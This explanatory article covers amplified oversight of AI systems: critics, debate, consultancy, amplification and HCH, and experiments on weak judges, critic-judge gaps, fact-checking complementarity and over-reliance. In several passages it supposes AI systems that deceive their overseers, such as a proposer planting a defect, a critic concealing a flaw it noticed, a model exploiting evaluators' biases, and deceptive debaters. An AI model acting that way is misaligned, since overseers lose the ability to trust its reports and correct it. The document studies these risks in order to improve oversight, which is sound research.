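# How capable must the checker be in amplified oversight, and what does competence mean for it?

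## Which parts of an oversight scheme do the checking?

Amplified oversight is the use of AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, including systems that outperform human experts at the task under review. Much of the literature calls it scalable oversight. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) attributes the newer name to Shah and colleagues and explains that it avoids an ambiguity, since "scalable" can also describe oversight of a very large number of outputs, which is a different problem from overseeing outputs that are too hard to judge.

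Amplified oversight is needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the first model towards answers the second scores highly. The method works only as well as people judge, so if they regularly make the same mistake, training rewards it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warn that a model may learn to give answers that look good to a careless evaluator but have systematic flaws that exploit the evaluator's biases.

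Even careful evaluators can struggle to judge a model's work. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes the human as fast becoming the weak link, because each generation of models produces longer and more complex outputs and people still judge them under time pressure. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of tasks "beyond human scale". One person, however careful, can neither do these tasks nor take in enough to judge an attempt. The results would eventually show whether an attempt was good, but they may take years, which is too slow for training. Developers then tend to use something easier to measure, such as user satisfaction, and a model that optimises hard for it may learn to make things look better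 than they are.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a demanding target for amplified oversight. A person's feedback on an output should be as good as it would be if they understood all the system's reasons for producing it and could reflect on the decision without limit. The practical proposal is to have AI systems do the searching, so that the person has less to judge. In the paper's example, a second AI finds a flaw in a few lines of a legal contract several thousand pages long, and the lawyer reads only those lines. A computer program also works as an example, and makes the division of labour easier to see.

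### A program too long to read

Suppose a language model has written a 2,000-line program that handles withdrawals for a bank. A reviewer must approve or reject it but has time to read only about 200 lines carefully. The program has one serious defect. It checks that the customer's balance covers the withdrawal around line 640 and deducts the money around line 1,410. Each passage looks fine on its own, but the program doesn't lock the account in between, so a customer who sends two requests at the same moment can pass the check twice and withdraw the same money twice.

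The proposer is the model whose answer, plan or action needs checking, in this case the model that wrote the program. A checker is any part of the scheme that evaluates the proposal.

In the simplest arrangement, a second model reads all 2,000 lines and reports to the reviewer that lines 640 and 1,410 together allow a double withdrawal. That model is a critic, which reports flaws, or their absence, to a separate judge. The reviewer is the judge, the human or model whose verdict becomes the decision (or, during training, the reward). Instead of checking the whole program, the reviewer checks two passages and a claim about them. This arrangement assumes, as Saunders and colleagues state, that evaluating the assistance is simpler than evaluating the original work, just as confirming a bug is easier than finding one.

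The assumption is safer when the critic reports a bug than when it reports that there are none. The reviewer can check the reported bug by looking up lines 640 and 1,410, but "no flaws found" gives the reviewer no lines to look up, so it adds only the critic's word to what they already knew.

Even a reported bug may be hard to confirm. Another part of the program might prevent the double withdrawal, and the reviewer may not have time to look for it. A further model could criticise the report. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) extends this idea by letting each criticism be criticised in turn until the dispute reaches a point that a person can judge. In the paper's proposed debate game, two models receive the same question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks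 a winner, following an instruction such as to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing. Training rewards winning, and the game is zero-sum, so one debater can win only if the other loses.

Here the question is whether the program is safe to deploy. One debater answers yes. The other answers no and describes the double withdrawal. The first replies that the database rejects any deduction that would take a balance below zero, and quotes the line that sets this rule. The second quotes the next line, which switches the rule off for business accounts, and the first has no reply. The judge has only one short passage to read. In Irving and colleagues' account, the debate ends when a debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. It shouldn't end just because the judge feels certain, since the judge may have felt certain two statements earlier and been wrong.

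Both debaters make proposals and check each other's, while the judge checks the last point they still dispute and then decides. The judge never reads the whole program, and the debaters may reveal small parts of a long document as long as they cannot fake what they reveal. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a novice at Go, who cannot evaluate a master's move but can count the score once two masters have finished the game. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which they say experiments must test in each setting.

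Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and no opponent replies, leaving the judge as the only checker. If the consultant argues that the program is safe, the judge hears about the database rule, sees the line that sets it, and may well approve. Comparing the verdicts from debate and consultancy gives an idea of how much the opponent contributes.

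Amplification puts the reviewer at the start of the process. Christiano and colleagues give a human expert several copies of the current model. The human breaks a question into subquestions, the copies answer them, and the human combines the answers. Our reviewer might ask one copy which functions change a balance, another what each of those functions assumes when it starts, and another whether anything could change the balance between the check and the deduction. Each copy reads a small part of the code, and the reviewer may never see all of it. The human and the copies together are the overseer, which both checks and decides. Every copy is weaker than the model that wrote the program, so any extra strength has to come from their number and the way the reviewer divides the work. That division matters because nobody will find the defect in the bank program unless somebody asks a question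 that connects line 640 with line 1,410.

Amplification, then, means building a stronger system from a human and many calls to a weaker model. Such a system is slow, so the next step is distillation, in which developers train a faster model to imitate or satisfy it. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the method, writes the cycle in one line. Starting from a human H and a simple agent A[0],

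A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])),

so that each round's trained model becomes an assistant in the next round. Christiano and colleagues expect the overseer at every stage to be "modestly smarter" than one copy of the model working alone, and the model to chase this moving target.

The roles depend partly on the kind of training. In the version that Christiano and colleagues implement, the model learns to predict the overseer's answers, so the overseer demonstrates and has no separate proposal to check. They suspect that many important applications would instead use the overseer to supply a reward, in which case it would check a proposer's work, as with the bank program. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a mixture in which the model M imitates the amplified system, and that system, which contains M, also oversees M by inspecting it from time to time.

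Theorists also use an idealised limit of amplification called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", which Pace, in *Humans Consulting HCH*, credits to Paul Christiano. In HCH, a person has a question-answering machine that answers exactly as the person would if they had the machine. Whoever consults it is in effect consulting a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. In the notation above, HCH = Amplify(H, HCH). Theorists use it as a precise stand-in for what a person would conclude with unlimited help of this kind.

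### More capable than whom, and at what?

"The checker must be more capable" doesn't specify what the checker must be more capable than. It could mean the unaided human. That seems like a minimum requirement for a critic, since the reviewer could otherwise skip its report and read the code, though a critic of equal skill might still be useful if it missed different bugs than the reviewer.

It could also mean more capable than the judge who receives the report. The two comparisons are the same if the judge is an unaided human reviewer. They differ if the judge is a model or a reviewer who already has good tools, because a critic may then find more than an unaided human would and still report nothing new to the judge. Experiments on critics can measure how much better than the judge a critic has to be.

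Competence could also mean being more capable than the proposer. A critic weaker than the program's author may well catch careless mistakes, but it is less likely to catch a defect the author tried to hide.

Debate and amplification differ in how capable the checker must be relative to the proposer. In debate, the two debaters are normally copies of the same model, so they are equally capable, and the judge is weaker than both by design. Debate would have no purpose if the judge had to be stronger than the proposer, but the judge may still need some minimum ability, an idea that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* takes from earlier work on debate. In amplification, the human and each assistant may individually be weaker than the proposer, but the hope is that the overseer they form together will be at least as capable.

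To call a checker capable, we also need to say at what task. Saunders and colleagues distinguish producing an answer, telling whether a given answer contains a flaw, and stating the flaw in words. For the bank program, these tasks are writing the program, saying whether it is safe, and pointing to lines 640 and 1,410.

Recognising a correct answer can be easier than producing one. Somebody who could never complete a hard sudoku can check a finished grid in a minute. Saunders and colleagues use this to answer the objection that a model can't usefully criticise its own work because it would have avoided any mistakes it understood, when recognising an error may be easier than avoiding it.

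A model can also judge that something is probably flawed without finding the specific flaw. It might rate the bank program as probably defective because the code looks hurried, with no idea where the defect is. Saunders and colleagues describe a similar case in which a model guesses from the writing style who wrote an answer, has learned that this person's answers tend to have flaws, and marks the answer down. Such a verdict could be good enough from a judge, but it is nearly useless from a critic because it gives the reviewer nothing specific to check. Practice in writing critiques may not always fix this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* raises the possibility that a model's reasons come from statistical patterns in a large body of data and have no short description in words.

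The reviewer who receives a critique needs a still narrower skill, which is telling whether a reported flaw is real. A person can be good at this without being able to tell whether 2,000 lines of code are safe.

### Competence and trustworthiness

All these abilities are part of competence, which means being able to check well. Trustworthiness means reporting what one finds. Saunders and colleagues write of relevant knowledge that models "cannot or do not" put into their critiques. A model that cannot include what it knows lacks competence in that respect, and one that can but does not may be untrustworthy.

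A reviewer has trouble telling whether a critic missed a flaw or concealed it. If the critic writes "no flaws found" about the bank program, it may have missed the double withdrawal, or it may have noticed and left it out, and the report is the same either way. A more capable critic helps only with the first problem. It could make the second more likely if developers get that capability by using a copy of the proposer as the critic. The copy probably knows what the proposer knew, but if the proposer left the defect in on purpose, the copy may withhold it for the same reason.

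*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* argues that, in amplification, a human who depends on assistants for summaries and predictions can end up making whatever decision the phrasing favours, even when every sentence is true. A shared bias is enough to cause this, even if the assistants don't conspire. Debate is partly an attempt to need less trust. A debater gains by exposing its opponent, whatever else it might prefer, so only the judge has to care about the truth.

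The judge also has to keep evaluating answers independently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that people who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation may come to defer to the assistant every time. If a judge defers to a critic in this way, the critic is making the decisions, so it needs the competence and trustworthiness that the scheme required of the judge. A claim that the checker must be more capable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is being compared, on which ability, and in which arrangement.

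## Must a critic be better than the judge it assists?

A critic helps if the judge gives better verdicts with the critic's report than without it. Even a far more skilled critic might not help if the judge can't follow the report or doesn't check it. Whether a critic helps therefore depends on how much better it is than the unaided judge at telling correct work from incorrect work (the critic-judge gap), and on how much that advantage improves the judge's verdicts.

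Early experiments with language-model critics mostly showed that critics can help people. Saunders and colleagues trained models to summarise one aspect of a short text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary places a story about "Minecraft Steve" in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. People who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. When a human had written a summary to mislead, readers with critiques found the planted flaw 50% more often.

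Larger models were generally better at criticising their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to find. But Saunders and his co-authors found no clear sign that models' ability to state a flaw was catching up with their ability to detect one as they grew.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs*, trained critics for computer code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Neither study was designed to find how much better than the judge a critic has to be.

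### An experiment with weaker judges

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) addressed that question with models in every role. A proposer model solves a problem, and a second copy of the same model, the critic, reasons about the solution and states whether it agrees. The two then exchange rebuttals, and a weaker model from the same family, the judge, decides whether the solution is correct. The judge can see the whole problem, so the critic can offer better analysis but no private information.

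The problems came from CodeContests+, a collection of programming-contest tasks with hidden tests, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. In June 2026 the team added competition mathematics. Software can mark all of these, so the researchers knew which solutions were correct, but the judge did not. The proposers solved between 60% and 74% of the code problems and puzzles.

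The team compared four conditions, in which the judge saw the answer alone, the answer with the proposer's own explanations (consultancy), the answer with one critique, or a full debate with rebuttals. The consultant defended the answer it had arrived at. In the earlier *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues assigned the consultant a side at random and found that debate beat consultancy on every task. Random assignment makes consultancy easy to beat because many consultants must argue for a wrong answer, whereas consultants that choose their own answers are usually right.

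### Scoring a judge that always agrees

When most solutions are correct, a judge can score well by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues give the example of a proposer that is right 60.8% of the time. A judge that always agrees with it is 60.8% accurate but catches no mistakes.

They preferred macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions. For each group, precision is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are true, and recall is the share of solutions in that group that the judge identifies. Then

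F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. For the judge that always agrees, precision on correct solutions is 0.608 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.756. It never identifies an incorrect solution, so its F1 for that group is 0. The average is 0.378.

A second measure, Youden's J, uses only the two recalls:

J = recall on correct solutions + recall on incorrect solutions − 1.

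The judge that always agrees scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A judge that guesses at random also scores 0 on average, however often it says yes, and a perfect judge scores 1. The example comes from a discussion of the Opus pair on the puzzles, but it is best read as an illustration, because the actual judge rejected some solutions and scored 0.615 in consultancy.

### How much the critic helped

The macro-F1 scores that Elasky and colleagues report, with each judge's score on the answer alone as the starting point, are as follows.

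| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
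| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy in the first five rows, by 14 to 16 points of macro-F1 in four of them and by about 6 points for gpt-oss on maths. In the last three rows, the difference between debate and consultancy was not distinguishable from chance.

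The fifth row is weaker evidence for critics than it looks, because the critic only made up for the accuracy lost when the judge read the proposer's explanation. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 on maths when it saw only the answer, 0.682 when the proposer also explained it (consultancy), and 0.746 in debate. Consultancy also lowered the judge's maths score in the larger Qwen pair, but there a single critique raised it to about 7 points above the answer-only score.

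Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. From consultancy to debate, wrong approvals fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all verdicts for the Gemini pair, from 27.7% to 18.5% for the Opus pair, and from 16.0% to 8.7% for the larger Qwen pair on code. The judge in that Qwen pair approved about three in five faulty programs under consultancy and about one in three under debate. Wrongful rejections hardly changed. If the verdicts serve as rewards in training, wrong approvals are the more worrying error because they reward a model for bad work.

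The Opus pair shows that a critic can also keep a judge from rejecting correct answers. When the Opus judge saw only the answer, it often worked out a slightly wrong rule for the puzzle and rejected a correct grid. These wrongful rejections made up 21% of its verdicts, and one critique reduced them to below 1%.

Rebuttals added almost nothing. On the code and puzzle tasks where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. The critic's extra computation doesn't explain the gain either. When two independent consultants replaced one on code, the judge did no better in the larger Qwen pair and did worse in the smaller one. A second model helped when it examined the first answer, but not when it argued for another.

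*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports a more favourable result for repeated review. It compares 17 ways of checking the work of coding agents, using seven models, and recommends a separate, low-cost critic. Adding rounds or critics raised average accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points on one benchmark. The agent revises its work after each review, so another round gives the critic a new version to examine. In the debates, the solution stayed fixed, and later rounds only gave both sides more chances to discuss it.

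### The critic-judge gap

People often justify critics by saying that checking is easier than producing. On code and puzzles, this was true of every pair. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems and correctly classified 76% to 91% of the solutions. This advantage isn't enough to make a critic useful, since in some of these pairs the critic made no difference. The experiment can't show whether a critic needs the advantage, because no pair lacked it.

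The pairs did differ in how the critic compared with its own judge. The team scored each critic's "agree" or "disagree" as a verdict and compared it with the judge's verdict on the answer alone. Based on their counts, the critic's macro-F1 was nearly 20 points above the judge's for the larger Qwen pair on code, about 18 above for Gemini, and about 12 above for Opus. For the smaller Qwen pair, it was less than a point above. The gpt-oss critic did somewhat worse on code than its judge.

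The gains from a single critique, compared with seeing the answer alone, follow the same order: 18.5, 17.7, 14.0, 2.3 and −1.6 points. In the pairs with a large gap, the judge ended within 3 points of the critic's own score. So the critic's ability roughly limited how well the judge could do with its help.

The judge's ability to solve the problems mattered much less. One judge solved only 12.5% of the tasks on its own but still gave better verdicts with a critic. It needed to recognise that a stated rule failed on one of the example grids, which is far easier than discovering the right rule.

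The team also changed the size of the gap directly, which is stronger evidence than comparing different pairs. They kept the larger Qwen pair's transcripts on code and replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model that had written them. The change raised the judge's score in consultancy from 0.692 to 0.805 but its score in debate only from 0.833 to 0.837, so the benefit of debate over consultancy shrank from 14 points to about 3.

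When the critic and judge were the same model, a single critique still added 4.6 points compared with showing the judge the answer alone. A critic therefore doesn't have to be a stronger model than the judge, but it does have to classify solutions better as a critic than the judge does unaided. Instructions can produce some of that difference, since the 122B model did better when prompted as a critic than as an unaided judge.

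The judge's instructions also account for a good part of the headline result. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence of its own code and to build an independent test. The 35B Qwen judge sometimes responded by inventing a failure. In one case, it rejected a program that both debaters had correctly approved, citing an error that a line in the code already prevented. With a simpler prompt, the judge's score rose from 0.692 to 0.774 in consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.847 in debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore fell from 14 points to about 7, the figure the team treats as reliable for this pair. The gpt-oss judge did worse with the simpler prompt, so no single prompt suited every judge.

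### Checking a critique or copying it

Elasky and colleagues infer that a critic is useful only if it classifies solutions better than the unaided judge and the judge checks what the critic reports instead of summarising it.

In one programming task, a critic helped a judge catch an error that the judge missed on its own. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure with one root, from n nodes so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given number s. The sum is smallest, at 2n − 1, when every other node hangs directly from the root. The proposer's program rejected only targets below n, so for three nodes it accepted a target of 3, even though the smallest possible sum is 5. On its own, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement, found that they worked, and approved the program. Given a critic's argument about the smallest sum, the judge built the three-node case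 itself, saw that the program produced a tree with the wrong sum, and rejected the program.

The gpt-oss judge handled a similar report differently. A program printed 4 when its input was 0, but the correct output was 1. The critic pointed to that input. The judge then drew up a table of results in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, though the program contained no such rule. The judge approved the program with a stated confidence of 99%.

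To see how common each pattern was, the team had another model, Claude Opus, read a sample of transcripts and record whether the judge had checked the answer itself. In the three pairs with large gaps, judges did so in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The critic seems to have made it less careful. No human had yet checked the ratings, so the size of this drop is more informative than the exact percentages.

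What the critic hands over also affects whether a judge can check it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim c together with a witness w, meaning something specific that lets a verifier evaluate the claim, such as a counterexample or a failing test. A critique of answer a to question q is valid for a verifier V with budget B if

Check_V(w; q, a, B) = UPHELD.

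The definition makes validity depend on the verifier and the time available, so the same report can be valid for an expert with an hour but not for a novice with five minutes. The three-node tree is a good witness because the judge could work through it in a few lines.

The evidence that the judge must also check the critic's work is weaker than the evidence that the critic must be better than the judge. In the five pairings on code and puzzles, either both conditions held or both failed. The gpt-oss judge had little to gain from checking its critic, because the critic was no better than the judge. To separate the two conditions, an experiment would need to pair a good critic with a careless judge, or a poor critic with a careful judge.

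Even the successful judges seem to have copied their critics a good deal. Each judge's recall was lower when the critic was wrong than when it was right, falling from 0.875 to 0.466 for the larger Qwen pair, from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss, and from 0.775 to 0.522 for the smaller Qwen pair. The recall of a judge that copied every verdict would fall from 1 to 0, so these judges did sometimes overrule a mistaken critic. Copying may not explain the whole drop, since critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which the judge would find harder too. Even so, Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from the critic's better classification and that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping", even though it was prompted to verify the solution for itself.

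This is compatible with the high rates of checking, because the reviewer measured those rates only on verdicts that turned out to be correct. A judge may check the critic's argument carefully without considering anything the critic left out. That is enough when the critic is right, but not when the critic misses a flaw, because the judge is then checking the wrong part of the solution.

The critics' main error was missing flaws. Depending on the pair, 7% to 20% of all solutions were wrong but approved by the critic. On the puzzles, this usually happened because the critic checked the grid against the proposer's rule without checking whether the rule fitted the examples.

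McAleese and colleagues had found that code critics sometimes invent flaws. In this study, critics did so on under 2% of puzzle solutions and 3% to 11% of code solutions. In one case, the critic traced a correct program but skipped a line that updates a counter, so it got the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the skipped line, the critic repeated the same faulty trace. The study's explanation is that several worked examples quickly expose a false claim about a puzzle, while a false account of what a program does can look convincing to anyone who doesn't run it.

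*ProofCouncil* (2026) found both kinds of error in critics of mathematical proofs. On one open problem, the critic accepted a proof that human referees later rejected because it relied on a technical claim that the cited papers didn't prove. The researchers then gave the proof to GPT-5.5-Pro, which partly identified the weak point but underestimated its importance and called for only minor revisions. On another problem, the critic rejected every version of a solution that the referees considered correct apart from minor revisions.

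A third problem suggests that a critic needs more than ability. One critic, which had followed the proof through its earlier drafts, accepted intermediate versions at seven iterations. A fresh critic rejected all of these versions, and the referees agreed that the solution was incomplete. This is a single case, but it fits the pattern on the puzzles, where critics went wrong by accepting the proposer's view of the problem.

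### Doubts about the result

A commenter on the June post who had worked on earlier debate experiments rightly objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly split, even when they are guessing. If half the solutions are right, a judge that approves half of them at random scores 0.5, while one that approves 90% at random scores about 0.4. Judges approve more often in consultancy, so debate might score higher even if it doesn't improve their judgement.

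In reply, the team calculated what a judge would score by guessing if it approved solutions as often as the real one did. For the larger Qwen pair on code, guessing would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. That is a difference of about 1 point, while the measured difference was 14 points. The team also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which guessing can't raise, and found a significant gain in the same five pairings. The choice of measure still affects how large some gains look. For the larger Qwen pair on maths, the gain is 15.5 points in macro-F1, 6.3 points in the average of the two recalls, and 2.5 points in accuracy.

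There are also only eight pairings, involving five pairs of models, so some other difference between the models could explain which judges benefited. The sample sizes don't rule out small effects either. On code, the team could have missed a gain of up to 3 to 5 points in the pairs where they found none.

Every judge came from the same family as its critic, and another commenter suggested that this could distort the result in either direction. A judge might follow a related model's arguments more easily, which would make the critic look more useful than it would be to other judges. Or the two might share blind spots, so that a critic from another family would help more. The team thought shared blind spots more likely and promised to test mixed pairs, but the post reports no such results. *Inference only debate experiments using math problems* (2024) gives some support to the first possibility.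 Its GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, and its Llama2-7B judge sided most often with the Llama2-13B debater. A human reviewer has neither this familiarity with the critic nor the same blind spots, so the gap needed between critic and judge could be larger or smaller than these experiments suggest.

Two of the same authors, Elasky and Nakasako, had reported mostly negative results in February 2026. With smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini as debater and GPT-5-nano as judge, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. In many of those debates, two models each proposed and defended a solution. When both solutions were wrong, the judge tended to conclude that one must be right. On one set of coding tasks, the judge approved 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, 39% after consultancy, and 30% when it saw no speeches.

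The team later attributed much of that figure to faulty tasks. Some tests failed programs that met the written specification, so a debater could defend a reasonable program and the scoring would still count the judge's approval as a mistake. The team also dropped the format with two proposers, because the debaters had little reason to engage with each other's work. These changes make the later study more trustworthy, but they also mean that its favourable result comes from one particular setup, in which a critic examines a single solution to a problem with a clear right answer.

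The most serious doubt concerns the critic's motives. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also said that the arrangement "sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a checking procedure with extra steps, and that safety research needs to test debaters who are trying to win. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debate isn't adversarial. The critic's instructions describe a collaborative review, and the rewards they propose for future training would penalise both models for agreeing on a wrong answer. They plan to train models in both this version of the game and a zero-sum version, but so far they have only prompted models and haven't trained them on the judge's verdicts. If a critic tried to deceive the judge, a larger critic-judge gap would make the deception harder for the judge to notice.

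## Can a checker that is no better than the person still help?

In the experiments with weaker judges, critics helped when they classified solutions better than the unaided judge did (the critic-judge gap). This gap compares averages, and a checker that is worse than a person on average can still be right about some of the cases the person gets wrong, just as a mediocre proofreader may catch a typo the author missed. Researchers call a human and an AI system complementary when some way of combining their judgements gives better results than either achieves alone.

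### A thousand yes-or-no questions

Suppose a person answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 80% right, and a checker answers the same questions and gets 70% right. How much the checker can add depends on which 300 questions it gets wrong. If its errors are independent of the person's, it is right 70% of the time whether or not the person is right. If its errors overlap with the person's as much as possible, it is wrong on all 200 questions the person got wrong and on 100 others.

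| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 700 |
| Only the person right | 240 | 100 |
| Only the checker right | 140 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 200 |

If their errors are independent, the person and the checker disagree on 380 questions, which include 140 of the person's 200 errors. Accuracy stays at 80% if the person keeps all their own answers, and falls to 70% if they switch to the checker's answer at every disagreement. But if they recheck the 380 questions and correct half of the 140 errors without changing any right answers, they get 870 questions right, or 87%.

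Part of that gain comes from the person answering some questions a second time. If they had re-examined 380 questions at random, they would have come across about 76 of their errors and corrected 38, for an accuracy of about 84%. The rest of the gain comes from using the checker to choose questions the person is more likely to have got wrong. The person is wrong on 37% of the questions where the two disagree, but on only 10% of those where they agree.

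The person also has to keep their correct answers. They were right the first time on 240 of the 380 disagreements, and if they switch to the wrong answer on 70 of those after a second look, they cancel out the 70 corrections.

With shared errors, the person and the checker disagree on only 100 questions, and the person is right on all of them. A second look can't correct any answers and may change right ones to wrong ones, even though the checker is as accurate as before. A useful checker must therefore have information that the person lacks, and someone must use it in a way that corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

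### Dividing the work by confidence

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for complementarity in a realistic task, checking the facts in AI-written answers. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer. The researchers recruited the human raters through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. The raters could search the web.

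The AI rater was a Gemini 1.5 Pro model further trained on fact-checks written by people. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained how they related to each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of remaining runs that gave this verdict as the model's confidence.

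Here the people were less accurate than the AI. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, the majority of several raters 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%), and the AI rater 87.7%. The researchers kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority otherwise. On the 280 of 1,918 sentences that went to people under this rule, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The combination was therefore right 89.3% of the time overall, better than either alone.

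The size of the gain follows from a simple product:

gain = share of cases given to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − the AI's accuracy on them).

With these figures, that is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. The rule worked because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy and the sentences that were hard for the AI were less hard for people. The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to report the result, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it should, though a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

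### What the person should see

The AI was weaker than the people on those 280 sentences, so Jain and colleagues could test whether a weaker assistant still helps. They divided raters from the same pool as before, some of whom had already taken part, into ten groups. One group worked unaided and was right 67.3% of the time, counting each rater separately. The others saw different parts of the AI's report. Accuracy rose significantly, to 73.3%, only in the group that saw the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

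An average like this can hide two opposite effects. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given while the work was under way, Bridgers (2024) explained how to separate them by analysing the cases where the AI is right and the cases where it is wrong separately. If assisted people do worse than unaided people where the AI is wrong, they trust it too much (over-reliance). If they still make mistakes where the AI is right, they may trust it too little.

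Raters who saw the AI's verdict, evidence and reasoning reached 86% accuracy where the AI was right, compared with 71.3% unaided, but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score but without the evidence also caused over-reliance. The verdict alone may have done so too, but the drop in accuracy was not statistically clear. In a later test, a cash bonus for accuracy didn't eliminate the over-reliance.

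Quotations alone raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy was 61.5% without the quotations and 64.0% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The assistant's judgement was worse than the raters' own on these sentences, but it was still good at finding relevant pages.

One group of raters saw two full reports arguing for opposite verdicts, a simple kind of debate. They showed no over-reliance, but they were right only 64.9% of the time. Together, the reports were twice as long as any other kind of assistance, and raters may have ignored them.

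When Jain and colleagues ran the quotations-only version with more raters per sentence, the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of that improvement may be due to practice, because raters from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the accuracy of unaided individuals had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and the quotations no longer helped, with the combined system scoring 90.3% without them and 90.5% with them. The full report, including verdict and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Perhaps practised raters had learned to find the evidence themselves, so they no longer learned anything new from the assistant.

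### Reading the AI's answer first

People may side with an AI system even when they set out to check it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) first re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. On general-knowledge questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and accuracy was highest when they hadn't talked to it at all. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. They found no such pattern in the experiment's other task, which asked about long stories.

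This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if no one checks anything. If a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and a model gets 75% of every kind of question right, the pair will score 20% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%, which is 5 points more than the model alone. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the same person adds only 0.2 points, and the model's errors on the other questions still go unnoticed.

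For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

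The research questions didn't help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by accepting all of them.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Several said this was because they had found nothing that contradicted the AI. That is only weak evidence that the answer was right if their search was unlikely to find a contradiction. Domain experts reviewed GPT-4's research questions for the answers it had got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

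Reading the AI's answer first can lead the person to repeat the AI's mistakes instead of making independent ones, so disagreement between them no longer reveals those mistakes. The DeepMind rule avoided the simplest form of this problem because the unaided raters never saw the AI's verdict.

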